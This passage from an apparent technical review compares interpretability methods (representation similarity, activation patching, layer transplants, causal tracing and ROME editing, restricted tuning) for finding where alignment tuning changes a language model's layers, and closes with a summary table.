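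This makes modest changes in CKA hard to interpret, such as the drop that Zhao and colleagues found in the last layers of the 32B OLMo 2 model. The states of many inputs may have moved a little, or those of a small group may have moved a lot. Alignment could plausibly cause the second pattern, for instance by moving the states of harmful prompts away from the others. Recomputing CKA without the states that moved farthest would help distinguish the two.

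### What patches and transplants include

A patched residual state carries everything the model has computed up to that point. In the two-weight model, patching the tuned state after layer 1 into the base model gives 11, the same as transplanting layer 1. Patching the state after layer 2 gives the full tuned output of 11.55, although transplanting layer 2 alone adds only 0.5 to the base output.

Subtracting one patch from the next doesn't fully solve this. It assigns 1.0 to layer 1 and 0.55 to layer 2, so the shared 0.05 always goes to the later layer. Patching a single head or neuron is more selective, but it can still include changes from earlier layers, as seems to have happened with the middle-layer heads in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

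Copying weights avoids inherited changes, but a transplanted layer may not match its new neighbours. Suppose tuning had changed the sign of both weights, to −1 and −10. The output would still be 10, but transplanting either layer into the base model would give −10. Each layer would appear to have a large effect even though tuning had left the function unchanged. A mismatch can also hide a useful change if the transplanted layer depends on a signal that its new neighbours don't provide.

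Such a severe mismatch is unlikely between a base model and its tuned version, because tuning starts from the base model's weights. Zheng and colleagues' hybrids all solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, with no sign of damage at the joins. The risk is probably greater after longer training or between models from different training runs.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Correctly locating where a model carries information may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, can recall. To locate each fact, they used a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the subject's embeddings, restores the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at one token, and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns.

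They then edited the MLP in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. The editing method, ROME, changes the MLP's down matrix. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

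These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and it helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing experiment.

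Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The same may be true of chat preferences, which a model can learn in its bottom layer alone. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their explanation. Rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so the depth at which information enters the residual stream should matter.

Causal tracing still shows where information affects the answer as the model runs. The experiment covers only single facts in one fairly small pretrained model, while alignment changes many behaviours at once. But the result weakens any argument that a behaviour must have been learned in a layer because patching that layer has a large effect.

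### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Typical location found | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | How far did training move this layer's weights? | Late layers in some SFT experiments, but no consistent pattern in official releases | Ignores how sensitive the output is to those weights |
| Representation similarity | How much do the models' hidden states differ by this depth? | Near the output | Includes all earlier changes, and the score can change without a change in function |
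| Layerwise decoding | At what depth does the prediction form? | Late layers, often later after tuning | Misses information that the output head can't yet decode |
| Activation patching | Where does information that affects the answer pass? | Often middle-layer attention heads | Includes the effects of changes made in earlier layers |
| Layer or component transplant | Which new weights are enough to change the behaviour? | Shallow MLP neurons for some format instructions, middle layers for sycophancy and program efficiency | The new weights may not match their neighbours, and some effects need several layers to change together |
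| Restricted tuning | Where can training produce the behaviour? | The bottom layer for chat preferences, early or middle layers for much mathematics training | Ordinary training may use other layers, and a poor learning rate can make a layer look unsuitable |
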